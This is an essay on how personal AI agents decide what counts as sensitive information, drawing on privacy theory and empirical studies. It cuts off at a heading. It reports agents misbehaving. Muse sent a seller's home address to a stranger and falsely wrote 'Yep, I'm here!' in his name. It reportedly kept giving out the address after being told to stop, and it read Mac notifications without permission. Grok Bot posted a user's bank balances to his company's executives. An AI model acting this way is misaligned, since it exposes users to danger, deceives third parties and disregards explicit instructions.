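# Who decides what counts as sensitive when a personal AI agent holds everything about you

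## The decision a personal agent has to make

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user and has standing access to that user's data and accounts, such as mail, messages, files, a calendar and sometimes a bank account. Its errands involve giving other people information. A restaurant needs a name and a time, a courier needs an address, and a doctor's receptionist may ask what the trouble is. So before each message goes out, someone or something has to decide which facts it contains, who gets them and in how much detail. The user may have decided this beforehand, or the model that drives the agent may work it out from what it knows. If the user has said nothing, the agent may instead follow a rule set by the company that runs it, by a legislature or by custom.

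One small transaction can involve all of these. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an agent that Meta had launched a few days earlier, deal with the buyers. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address for the pickup and, when the buyer arrived late at night, replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports that the buyer told the Guardian he had brought his wife and daughter, gave up after twenty minutes, and believed throughout that he was writing to Robb. An hour later Muse sent him an apology for the missed appointment.

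### How the address got out

Robb had given Muse the address himself, as the pickup location. When he asked the agent to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always". According to Bot Mutiny, he thought Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, KSL's updated version of the Associated Press story, says the address was part of a broader template for answering prospective buyers.

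The declaration is the easiest element to find. Robb typed in an address and pressed "Allow Always", which told Muse it could answer buyers without asking him each time. Meta's software treated this as permission to send strangers to his building too, but Robb did not think he had agreed to that.

There is also some evidence that Muse inferred permission. Muse wrote to Robb that he had supplied the pickup location for setting up the sale and had separately approved automatic replies, and that it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to give buyers the address. This explanation deserves some caution, because a language model's account of its own earlier conduct is generated text and may not match what happened inside the system. After going through the activity with Meta, Robb understood that the standing permission covered the template and that the template contained the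 address, in which case Muse would have had little to infer.

Robb had given no instruction about confirming a visit, and by default the product went ahead without confirmation. Meta could have chosen a different default. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Meta describes separate checks for certain steps, including sending email and making purchases. But the product sent a Marketplace reply containing a home address under the permission Robb had already given. Robb had assumed the default was stricter, and he says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

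Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, later said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That may well be correct, but Meta had checked only whether the software stayed within the setting, while Robb was objecting to how much the setting allowed.

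Two other incidents are harder to explain as a misunderstood button. Robb says he told Muse to stop giving out his address and then asked friends to test it, and that it "gave my address out to five people". If so, Muse failed to follow an express instruction, which is a fault regardless of who should decide what is sensitive. On another item, Muse apparently indicated that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Muse's conduct on the price could be checked against a number, while its conduct on the address before the first sale could only be checked against a permission that two parties could read differently.

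### What current agents can reach

Muse is one of several such products that reached consumers in 2026. OpenAI's dots, which Grantham-Philips describes as "always on" helpers, connect to ChatGPT and to workplace platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Both Muse and the dots run on dedicated cloud computers and keep working when the user is not watching.

Grok Bot comes from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI, formerly SpaceXAI, and has been in beta since August. The launch post, quoted in Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026), describes staff who run several bots in parallel, with specialists for the inbox, expenses or recruiting and a "chief of staff" bot above them. In late September the company let users link bank, card and investment accounts, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Two days later it introduced a version for whole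 teams. According to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), such a bot works with files and instructions, connections to other applications, credentials for outside services, and memories. Colleagues can invite it into a Slack channel, but each person's own conversations with it stay private. Banks have already noticed personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026).

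Users do not always know how much their agent can access. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, though he had not given it access. Meta's spokesperson replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and requires the user to turn on two separate permissions. Aten says he granted neither. In early October Apple announced new controls for macOS, citing agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

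A parcel company's app also holds a home address, but it has one main use for the address, and its designers decided in advance who would receive it. A personal agent holds the address alongside the calendar, bank statements and private messages, including what other people wrote in them, and it writes free-form messages to whomever the errand involves. Nobody at Meta could have reviewed the message that sent a buyer to Robb's building, because it did not exist until the agent composed it. Keeping different kinds of data in different apps was a safeguard, though few people thought of it as one, and it disappears once one system can read them all.

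*Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Grok Bot belonging to Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, posted a "monthly financial audit" in his company's executive Slack channel under his name. The post gave the balances of his personal accounts and broke down his spending on a home gym in a barn, including septic tank drains. When Mac confronted it, the bot replied "That's on me" and began checking whether the post was still up. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the leak came after agents had shared one cloud computer. The same audit would presumably have been decent work if the bot had sent it to Mac privately.

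### Keeping, deriving, using, passing on

Sensitivity can matter when an agent stores a fact, infers something new from it, uses it for the user, or shares it. Muse stored Robb's address for use in later replies. An agent that also had his calendar could infer which evenings his home is empty, which neither the address nor the calendar shows alone. It could use the address without telling anyone, say to look only for second-hand shops within walking distance of Robb's home, or it could pass the address to somebody else.

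People have reasonable complaints about all four. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto raised one about what the agent keeps. He pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, and that a user who later withdraws access cannot take back what the agent has seen. Aten's complaint is about what the agent gets to see.

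The main concern here is that an agent will share information with someone who has no obligation to the user. OpenAI lets users request the deletion of personal information, and Meta lets Muse's users delete their message history, but Robb has no such option with a buyer who knows where he lives. An agent that runs on its provider's computers has, in a sense, already passed the user's data to the provider, but most users who connect an inbox know that they are giving a company access to it. They cannot foresee which details from their emails the agent will include in a message to a third person.

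### The parts of an information flow

An information flow is a single act of passing information on. It has five elements: the type of data, the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, and the terms of the transfer (the conditions under which the information moves). This scheme comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, one of several accounts of what makes information sensitive. The theory holds that a flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of the context the information came from.

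| Part of the flow | Robb's address | Mac's bank balances |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Home address | Account balances and itemised spending |
| Data subject | Robb | Mac |
| Sender | Muse, writing as Robb | Grok Bot, posting as Mac |
| Recipient | A buyer Robb had never met | The executive team of Mac's company |
| Terms of transfer | For a pickup at an agreed price, without Robb's confirmation | An open post to everyone in the channel |

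Changing any one row can change the verdict. If the recipient were a courier Robb had booked, few people would object to the message. If Muse gave the buyer the nearest crossroads and withheld the street number until the pickup, the data type would be less precise and the sale could still go ahead. Robb himself raised the data subject when he said it could have been far worse if the stranger had gone to the home of "someone more vulnerable".

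The sender matters too. Robb had expected Muse's messages to carry some mark of where they came from, and a buyer who knew he was dealing with software might have asked whether the keyboard's owner had agreed to any of this. The terms also matter. If Robb had quickly said yes before Muse sent the address, the type, subject, sender and recipient would have been the same, but there would have been nothing to report. So we can't say whether a home address is sensitive without knowing whose it is, who is sending it, who receives it and on what terms.

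"Yep, I'm here!" was a separate flow of information. It was false, but if it had been true, a stranger outside the building would have learned that Robb was home at that hour. Many people would rather not share that fact, though it isn't on any list of sensitive data.

### Norms, preferences and three ways to decide

A privacy norm is what a community generally considers an appropriate flow of information, while a privacy preference is what one person wants done with a piece of information in a given situation. Sellers who offer pickup usually tell the buyer where to come once they have agreed on a price, so Muse's message looks unremarkable by the norm of the second-hand market. But Robb wanted Muse to ask him first. One could also argue that the norm was never that permissive, because it developed among sellers who knew that somebody was coming. Customs that developed among human senders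 may depend on conditions that an agent doesn't meet.

An agent that has to act on norms and preferences can get its answer in three ways:

- Declared sensitivity is what the user has fixed by saying so, through rules, labels, settings or answers to questions. Robb could have written "never give out my address without asking me".
- Inferred sensitivity is the model's own estimate, from norms, from the context or from the user's past conduct. Muse might have noticed that the buyer was a stranger and that Robb's calendar had him elsewhere that evening.
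- A default is the treatment that applies when the user has said nothing, and a provider, a law or a norm can set it. Meta could have required confirmation for any outgoing message that contains a home address.

In practice the three overlap. "Allow Always" was Robb's declaration, but Meta wrote the words and chose to offer two buttons, so what counts as the user's choice includes a good deal of the provider's judgement. The model also has to interpret a declaration. Even "never give out my address without asking me" leaves open whether the name of the building or a photograph of the front door counts, so the model has to infer again.

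Being able to predict what a person would mind sharing is different from having the right to decide what gets shared. Experiments can test how accurate the predictions are. But even if a model could predict nine times out of ten whether a given seller would be content to hand over an address, Robb could still say that it was his address and that nobody had asked him. At the same time, his claim to decide did not make him good at foreseeing what "Allow Always" would lead to, and he has warned that others could misread it in the same way.

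### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent over-discloses when it shares something the person would have wanted to keep back, and over-withholds when it keeps back something the person would have been content to share. Both errors depend on what that person would have wanted, so a message can satisfy every norm of the marketplace and still disclose more than Robb would like.

In his case and Mac's, the agent disclosed too much, but press coverage doesn't show that agents err mostly in that direction. Reporters will cover a stranger at the door but not a buyer who loses interest because the agent won't say where the keyboard is, and that seller may never learn why it didn't sell. It also isn't always obvious which choice is safer. While the buyer stood outside, Muse could have told him truthfully that nobody was home. That would have spared a family the wait, but it would also have told someone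 who now had the address that Robb was out.

An agent that cannot tell which error it is about to make can also escalate, which means handing the decision to the user. Robb had expected Muse to do this. But escalation takes the user's attention, and Robb had turned to Muse to avoid some online bargaining, so he would have had little reason to use an agent that checked every message with him. After the sale fell through, he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He told the Associated Press that he would consider turning it back on, and in the meantime he has been trying out Grok Bot.

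## What makes information sensitive

Robb and Meta could agree on what happened in the keyboard sale and still disagree about whether his address was sensitive, because people use the word in several ways. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) asked ten computer science students at a US university what sensitive information meant to them. Seven described it as information that could do harm if it leaked, seven as information only certain people should have, and five as information that could identify someone. Two said it depends on the person or the context. Every student gave at least two answers, and one gave four.

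Mixing the different meanings of "sensitive" does little harm in conversation. It causes more trouble when a personal agent is about to send a message, because the meanings often lead to different decisions about the same message. Identifiability matters to a hospital that publishes statistics, but it can be set aside here because an agent's messages usually make clear whom they are about. That leaves four accounts, in which sensitivity depends on the kind of data, how the information flows, the harm its use may cause, or whether a person minds.

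### Kinds of data

The simplest view is that some kinds of information, such as health, sex life and finances, are sensitive no matter who holds or receives them. Almost every information privacy law gives special protection to some such category. In *Sensitive Information*, Ohm (2015) complained that the idea had very little theory behind it, and surveyed dozens of laws and regulations to find what the protected categories had in common.

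A list of sensitive categories is useful because someone can write it before any message exists and check afterwards whether the agent followed it. A list can also shape the system that holds the data. Ohm (2025) suggests in *Focusing Privacy Law* that special rules for a category such as health may lead a company to split a database in two and let fewer employees open the sensitive half. Designers of a personal agent could similarly block its access to medical letters while it runs a shopping errand.

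Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls the approach of listing sensitive categories "a dead end". He argues that the categories are arbitrary, that many have boundaries too blurry to be useful, and that ordinary data can easily serve as a proxy for some of them. A simpler problem for a personal agent is that the list ignores who receives the information. A diagnosis is on the list whether the agent is sending it to the user's cardiologist or to someone buying a keyboard from the user. An agent that withheld every listed item could not book a medical appointment, and one that made exceptions for doctors, insurers and spouses would already be judging by recipient.

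### Flows

Recipients are central to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on all five elements of an information flow taken together. The theory divides social life into contexts such as medicine, education, family and trade, each with its own roles, purposes and norms about who may tell whom what. A patient tells a doctor how much he drinks so that the doctor can treat him, and the doctor may tell a specialist for the same reason. If the doctor told the patient's employer, the data type and subject would be the same, but the flow would break the norms of medicine.

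Nissenbaum calls the terms on which information is transferred the transmission principle. A doctor receives information in confidence, a tax office because the law requires it, and a friend often in exchange for confidences of his own. Consent is only one such principle, so a user's agreement does not by itself make a flow of information appropriate. In a passage that Ohm quotes, Nissenbaum, Katherine Strandburg and Salomé Viljoen write that privacy's variation between contexts is "keyed not to individual preferences and 'consent' but to disparate social spheres".

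In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, a talk to AI researchers, Mireshghallah (2025) gives an example involving seemingly harmless data. During a live demonstration in December 2024, OpenAI's staff gave ChatGPT the names of people in a Secret Santa and the present each was supposed to give, and asked it to write the email. ChatGPT's email told everyone about all the presents and reminded them to keep the presents a surprise. No legislature has listed Christmas presents as sensitive data, but anyone who has taken part in a Secret Santa knows that people shouldn't find out in advance what they will receive.

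Nissenbaum presumes that a new flow of information is unacceptable if it departs from an established norm. Defenders of the new flow can rebut this presumption by showing that the flow serves the purposes of the context, and wider moral and political values, better than the old norm did. If the theory relied on existing norms alone, no new practice could be acceptable.

Contextual integrity is a weaker theory where no norm has settled. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a discussion of school software among researchers who use the theory. Most of the nineteen high-school students in one study were comfortable with how such software handled their academic data, but students often have no choice about using it. Their comfort might have reflected a norm or mere compliance, and the discussion showed that this makes it hard to tell whether the theory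 is describing norms or prescribing them. At the same meeting, Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes people's expectations, for instance with a manipulative interface, until a questionable flow of information looks acceptable. Personal agents seem open to this. If thousands of sellers' agents give out addresses because of a button that a provider designed, buyers will come to expect it, and the provider can then defend the practice as customary.

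### Harm

One can also judge how sensitive information is by what somebody could do with it. After surveying statutes, Ohm concluded that sensitive information is connected to harms that affect individuals, and he recommended that lawyers borrow threat modelling from computer security. Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a set of data, how, and with what result, before deciding how much protection the data needs. Using this method, Ohm argued that the law should also recognise location data and some metadata as sensitive, because they carry a significant risk.

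Solove also starts from harm, but wants to drop the list. He thinks a regulator can learn nothing useful by looking at the data alone, and that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring it.

What makes information sensitive then depends largely on what counts as harm. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) sorts the vast majority of privacy harms into two categories. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, and the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that follows. One of Calo's examples of subjective harm is a landlord who listens in on his tenants.

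The distinction matters in the case of Shane Mac, whose Grok Bot posted his bank balances to his executives. If none of them used the figures against him, the post did him no objective harm, and an agent that forecast only objective harm might have allowed it. An agent that also forecast embarrassment would have had to predict how Mac in particular would feel. The harm account would then be much less independent of what each person minds.

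### The person who minds

The remaining account is that sensitivity depends on the individual's own attitude. Parent (1983) rejected the pure version of this view in *A New Definition of Privacy for the Law*, arguing that someone who willingly tells others intimate truths about himself, without caring who knows them, is still disclosing personal information.

Parent defines personal information by both custom and individual feeling. It includes whatever most people in a society keep from everyone outside a small circle of relatives and friends, as well as facts that a particular person keeps back because they are "acutely sensitive" about them, even though most people would not care. For the America of 1983, Parent listed sexual habits, drinking habits, income, health and the state of a marriage, but allowed that some of these might be everyday conversation ten years later. Parent's example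 of individual feeling was height. Most people do not mind who knows theirs, but a few might take extreme measures to hide it, and Parent thought anyone who discovered it by ingenious snooping would have invaded their privacy.

Under Parent's definition, a person who minds a great deal about a fact can make it personal information, but a fact that already counts as personal stays so even if the person it concerns doesn't mind sharing it. People can still tell others what they like about themselves, including their marriages, because Parent treats the right to privacy separately, as a protection against unjustified prying and disclosure by others. An agent built on the definition could handle every user's income with care and still pass on a salary figure when the user told it to.

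Parent also excluded from privacy anything already in the public record, such as newspapers, court proceedings and title offices. In Parent's view, a reader who comes across a sad story about a former child prodigy in an old newspaper has not invaded that person's privacy. In 1983 this exclusion did fairly little harm, because somebody had to go and look for the record. An agent can search the archive in seconds and mention what it finds in a dinner invitation. A follower of Nissenbaum would probably call that a breach, since the story has moved into a context with different norms. Because title offices record who owns which house, Parent's definition might also imply that a homeowner loses no privacy when an agent gives her address to a stalker.

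### Four hard cases

The accounts come apart on cases like these:

| Case | Kind of data | Flow | Harm | Person who minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A home address given to a buyer, a friend and a stalker | The same verdict for all three | Acceptable for the friend, and for the buyer after a deal | Small for the friend and most buyers, grave for the stalker | Robb minded the buyer having it without his approval |
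| A pregnancy before and after the announcement | Sensitive health data throughout | Depends on whom the announcement has reached | Depends on who could act on it, such as an employer | Depends on whom she wants to tell |
| A grocery list that reveals an illness | Harmless on its face | Acceptable to the grocer, not to an employer | Depends on what the recipient can work out and do | She may not know that there is anything to mind |
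| A fact that most people hide and this person proclaims | Sensitive | Depends on where the person proclaims it | Publicity may leave the risk in place | Not sensitive, though still personal for Parent |

An agent that judges sensitivity by flow or by harm has to know who the recipient really is. In a marketplace chat it usually doesn't, and a stalker may pose as a buyer. A crude rule against sharing a home address without the user's approval may work better here, because the agent can follow it without knowing who the recipient is.

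The crude rule handles the pregnancy badly because a list can't show that the news is already out. An agent that follows information flows can take that into account if it tracks who has been told. A woman who told her family on Sunday may be waiting until after a promotion round to tell her employer, but an agent that read the family's congratulations could easily conclude that everyone is allowed to know.

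A weekly order of gluten-free bread, flour and pasta suggests coeliac disease. The grocer needs the order, so the user would want her agent to send it. But suppose her new employer asks for proof of address and the agent sends the latest delivery invoice, which lists every item. She might object strongly if she thought about it, but she had no reason to write a rule about invoices.

The fourth case could be a man who lectures about his recovery from alcoholism. An agent that worked from a list of sensitive topics would withhold too much, perhaps by leaving his recovery out of a reply to a conference organiser who wanted to hear about it. But he may not want the agent to mention his drinking to a landlord, who could still turn him down because of it. His lectures show that he accepts sharing this with an audience, and the agent would only be guessing if it concluded anything from them about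 the landlord.

### Who decides, and whether there is anything to discover

How sensitivity is defined partly determines who decides what is sensitive. If the definition is a list, a provider or a legislature can write it before the user arrives, so it works well as a default. If sensitivity depends on whether a flow of information follows norms, whoever judges it must know those norms. An outsider can know them, and a language model may be able to judge too because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, though only experiments can show how well. If sensitivity depends on harm, an expert forecast is suitable, since a security analyst knows more than most users about how burglars and fraudsters work. If it depends on what a person minds, the natural course is to let that person declare it.

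These pairings are loose. A model can guess what a user considers sensitive, and legislators can consult experts on harm before they list sensitive categories. Still, a provider that defines sensitivity by category can sincerely report that it protected a user who feels exposed, and both may be right by their own definitions.

An outsider could discover much of what makes information sensitive, such as whether sellers usually give buyers their address, whether an insurer could use a grocery order, and perhaps whether Robb would be upset. A survey by Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo, summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, gives a rough idea of how much knowing the norms might help. It had 500 participants and 96 scenarios involving language models. People's privacy evaluations depended most on how appropriate they thought a flow of information was, as one would expect from contextual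 integrity, but the evaluations also varied substantially between individuals. An outsider who knew the norm would probably have predicted the group's evaluations fairly well, but any particular member's less well.

The pregnancy example shows why better guessing would not be enough. Until the woman has decided whom to tell, there may be no fact about her wishes for a model to find. Even if the model correctly predicts that she will tell her sister on Saturday, an agent that tells the sister on Friday takes away the woman's chance to share news that was hers to share.

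A user can choose to risk giving a stranger her address, but her choice does not reduce the danger. It is also not obvious that she can choose for a friend whose illness comes up in her messages, because the information is about the friend. It is reasonable to treat norms and harms as matters of fact, which others may know better than the user, and to leave decisions about acceptable risk or the timing of an announcement to the person they concern.

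### Facts that nobody disclosed

An agent can also pass on something the user never wrote down. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) separate two steps. A model can extract facts a user has stated, which is roughly what AI products call memory, and then derive something the user has not stated. They reserve the word "inference" for the second step. In their example, Alice asks a model to help her write a short email requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her position at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet the model can plausibly guess at all three. The email contains little information about them, so the model fills in the rest from its general knowledge of workplaces and how people write in them.

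Traces that are each weak evidence can be strong evidence together. Suppose, with invented figures, that one shopper in a hundred has coeliac disease, and that a certain pattern of groceries is thirty times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. For a shopper with that pattern, the odds of having the disease rise from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23 per cent. Suppose the shopper has also written to restaurants to ask about separate fryers, and that such questions are twenty times as common among people with the disease. The odds become 600:99, or about 86 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two traces are independent given whether the person has the disease. In practice they would overlap somewhat, so the true figure would be lower. A language model can make use of the second trace without doing explicit arithmetic. A personal agent has both the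 grocery orders and the messages to restaurants, while the grocer and the restaurants each have only their own part.

A list of sensitive items cannot prevent revealing inferences without also blocking ordinary tasks. If the list includes coeliac disease, the agent can still share an order for gluten-free bread, which can suggest the condition. Adding the bread to the list would prevent the agent from shopping for it. Solove concludes more generally that most ordinary data supports inferences about sensitive matters, so a law that also protects the data behind such inferences can end up protecting nearly everything.

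Ohm replied in 2025 that this argument overstates the power of inference. He distinguishes data that is intrinsically sensitive, such as a diagnosis, from data that reveals something sensitive only in combination with other data, and he would not protect the second kind just because an inference is theoretically possible. Regulators could publish lists of the inferences that have become practicable. He adds that the category of "personal data" likewise keeps expanding as analysts learn to identify people from small pieces of data, and that Solove himself had tried to save that category by focusing on how identifiable the data is. One of Ohm's examples is a 2022 judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice about Lithuanian declarations of interests. The referring court thought that readers could deduce something about a person's sexual orientation from the name of a spouse or partner.

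Ohm's distinction works best for a company that can decline to combine its datasets. A personal agent routinely combines its user's data, since much of its usefulness comes from doing so. Recipients can also derive sensitive information from what the agent shares. If the agent sent the grocery invoice to an employer, the employer's software could derive the illness from it even if the agent had not.

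Derived facts may also concern the future. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about flows of AI-generated information to recipients such as advertisers, government agencies and medical teams. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, respondents found a flow more appropriate when the information described something close in time than when it described something far in the future, particularly if it concerned identity or major life events. The five elements of a flow do not include how far ahead a prediction extends.

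### How people judged inferences about themselves

People rarely see what a model could derive about them, so Monteiro and colleagues built a tool to show them. It extracted the stated facts from a participant's exported ChatGPT history, derived inferences from them and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States each chose one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as relationships, interests and goals. For each category, the tool then added the inference it had scored as most sensitive among the rest. One inference was missing, which left 215 to judge.

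The participants were mostly curious. Their comfort with the inferences averaged 3.97 on a five-point scale, although 14 of the 18 rated at least one inference 2 or lower. They were least comfortable when an inference seemed both intrusive and surprising. Comfort averaged 1.74 for those 23 inferences, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that seemed intrusive but unsurprising. Fifteen participants brought up how the system could have known. One said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated. She had not foreseen that her earlier conversations could lead to that inference.

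Participants rated about 77 per cent of the inferences as accurate, but fifteen of the accurate ones made them uncomfortable. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. The uncomfortable inferences tended to concern emotional matters, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, and details of professional work such as unpublished research. A list of sensitive topics might well include gender identity, which came up in one of these inferences, but hardly anyone would think to list a research idea.

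Another 22 inferences were uncomfortable and wrong. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one participant had pasted in as true of that participant, and treated another's single request as a lasting habit. Apart from the harm account, the theories of sensitivity barely cover falsehoods. Parent classed the disclosure of false impressions as libel or slander, not as a privacy matter. In this small sample, however, more of the uncomfortable inferences were false than accurate, and an agent that passes on inferences can cause both kinds of discomfort with one message.

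The recipient made the largest difference to what participants would allow. Their comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when third-party tools used it to take actions for the user. Even the nine participants with high privacy concern averaged 3.56 for the platform. They reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but had made no such agreement with advertisers or third-party tools.

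This is good evidence for the flow account, because answers about the same inference about the same person differed depending on where it would go. The kind of data also mattered. When the platform would use the inferences, comfort averaged 3.11 for those about relationships and 4.17 for those about interests. But answers varied so much within each category that Monteiro and colleagues thought banning whole categories would be too restrictive.

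The drop between recipients is hard to interpret because each recipient had a different purpose. Some of the drop may reflect dislike of targeted advertising or automatic action more than distrust of whoever received the inference. About half of the participants found action-taking third parties too abstract to distinguish from advertisers, and one asked mid-survey what "third-party tools" meant. The survey did not include a manager, a landlord or a buyer on the doorstep, the sort of people a personal agent writes to. One participant gave "always ask me" as a rule, which would cover any third party and is what Robb had assumed Muse would do.

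## What people can declare, and how they are asked

A user who tells her agent "always ask me" has declared something, though all it settles is that she will decide later. People who write rules usually want the rules to settle more than that. A seller might tell her agent never to mention her health to buyers and to give her address only to those who have paid, and then expect it to deal with the next hundred messages without her. The argument for letting such rules decide what counts as sensitive has three premises and a conclusion:

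1. What is sensitive about a person depends on what that person minds.
2. The person knows better than anyone else what she minds.
3. She can express it in advance, in rules that also cover cases she has not met yet.
4. So her declaration should settle what the agent may pass on.

### Privacy as control

The idea that sensitivity depends on the person owes much to the view of privacy as control, which the American legal scholar Alan Westin made famous in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). Westin defined privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. On this view, a woman who chooses to tell her colleagues about her divorce loses no privacy, but she loses some if her agent tells them first, even if nobody thinks any worse of her.

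A user could have the right to set the rules even if she predicts her own wishes badly, so someone who defends her control on the basis of that right alone doesn't need to assume that people know best what they mind. But the agent can only follow what she typed or ticked. If that differs from what she had decided, the agent overrides her decision even by following her instructions faithfully. So even people who defend the right should care how often users' recorded rules match what they want.

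Westin's definition also limits the argument. It gives the claim to the person the information is about, so it supports a user's rules about her own divorce much better than her rules about her sister's divorce.

### Facebook settings and what users wanted

Researchers have checked Facebook's privacy settings more closely than most other preferences people declare, because they can compare the settings with what users say they wanted. The best-known studies are old, and Facebook has since overhauled its settings more than once.

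Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin (2012), in *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, examined the accounts of 65 students at Columbia University, using data from late 2010. Each student filled in a table with twelve kinds of content, such as family, alcohol and religion, and four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of the university network, and everyone. In each of the 48 cells, the student chose to show the content, hide it, or express no preference. A program then searched the text on the student's profile for keywords for each kind of content, and used four test accounts to check who could see it. Where the settings conflicted with the student's choices, the program showed the student the posts so that the student could say whether the conflict was a mistake.

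Of the 65 students, 95 per cent said that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. All 65 then confirmed at least one mistake in those settings. They confirmed 1,191 in total, or about 18 each, of which 778 exposed something they wanted to hide and 413 hid something they wanted to show.

Every student had at least one mistake, but one confirmed conflict was enough to count, and the program flagged an average of more than a thousand possible conflicts per student. The students planned to do nothing about 76 per cent of the mistakes they confirmed, perhaps because fixing them was too much trouble. Or a student who had ticked "hide" for alcohol in general may have cared less once he saw the actual post, in which case the mismatch came partly from his answer in the table. The true number of mistakes was probably higher, though, because the program ignored photographs and counted at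 most one mistake for each group of posts it showed.

In *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011) asked people about single photographs rather than broad categories. In May 2011 they recruited 200 Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Their program showed each user up to ten of the user's own photos, asked who should ideally be able to see each one, and compared the answer with the photo's privacy setting. Among 907 randomly chosen photos, the setting matched the owner's answer for 332, or 37 per cent. Another 443 were visible to more people than the owner wanted, and 132 to fewer. Forty-six photos were open to every Facebook user even though their owners wanted nobody else to see them.

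Facebook showed photos to everyone unless the user changed the setting, so many of these mismatches came from people who had declared nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 768 photos whose settings the owners had changed. These settings matched the owners' wishes only 39 per cent of the time, although the errors were now split almost evenly, with 254 photos too open and 218 too closed. The owners wanted 418 of the 768 photos to be visible to all their friends and nobody else. Showing all 768 to friends only would therefore have matched the owners' wishes 54 per cent of the time, more often than the settings they had chosen.

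The owners were not necessarily careless. Facebook applied one setting to a whole album, so they could not choose a different audience for a single picture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some owners may also have changed their minds since choosing the setting. They also counted all mismatches equally, although showing a holiday photo to friends of friends by mistake may bother nobody. A survey described in *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (2023) asked 184 Facebook users which audience they preferred for each of 29 profile items and how they felt about other audiences, which helps to separate minor mismatches from serious ones.

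More recent data suggest that people also lose track of what they have declared. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 American users in early 2023. They used a browser extension to read 18 of each user's settings and asked what the user believed each one to be. Every participant was wrong or unsure about at least one setting, and the average was 5.74. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2011, because Lowens and colleagues asked what people expected their settings to be, not what they wanted, and counted "I don't know" as a mismatch. Users who don't know what they have declared are unlikely to notice when it needs changing.

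In the photo study, users could apparently say what they wanted when looking at a particular picture, but they had more trouble turning those wishes into settings that covered their other pictures. This is mainly evidence against the premise that people can say in advance what they mind. However, Facebook's menus were crude, and people might do better with more detailed rules.

### Rules for sharing a location

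Location is a good test for finer rules, because whether a person minds sharing it depends on the time of day, the day of the week and the place, as well as on who is asking. A woman may be happy for colleagues to see that she is at the office at eleven, but not that she is at a clinic at the same hour. A rule that lists only who may see her location can't distinguish between the two.

In the 2000s Norman Sadeh's group built PeopleFinder, a mobile app that let people ask where their contacts were. Users wrote rules about who could see their location and could later review a log of requests. Sadeh (2008) reported on three pilots with more than 60 participants in total. For the twelve most active users, the rules they wrote were right 79 per cent of the time and rules learned by software were right 91 per cent of the time. The comparison includes any benefit users got from reviewing the log.

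These users seem to have been better at recognising wrong decisions than at writing rules to prevent them. The evidence is thin, because it comes from twelve people who used the application more than the others did. But it fits the photo study, and suggests that a person might declare what she minds by judging cases as they come up. The software would then have to work out the rule from those judgments, so the result would be partly an inference.

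Sadeh warned that users were unlikely to understand the rules they ended up with, and called this a source of vulnerability. A user can read the rule "colleagues, weekdays, nine to five", see that it is wrong for a day when she works from her mother's house, and change it. A statistical model can be more accurate but give her less control, because if the rule exists only as the model's weights, she may have to wait for a mistake before she notices the problem.

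### Asking about attitudes

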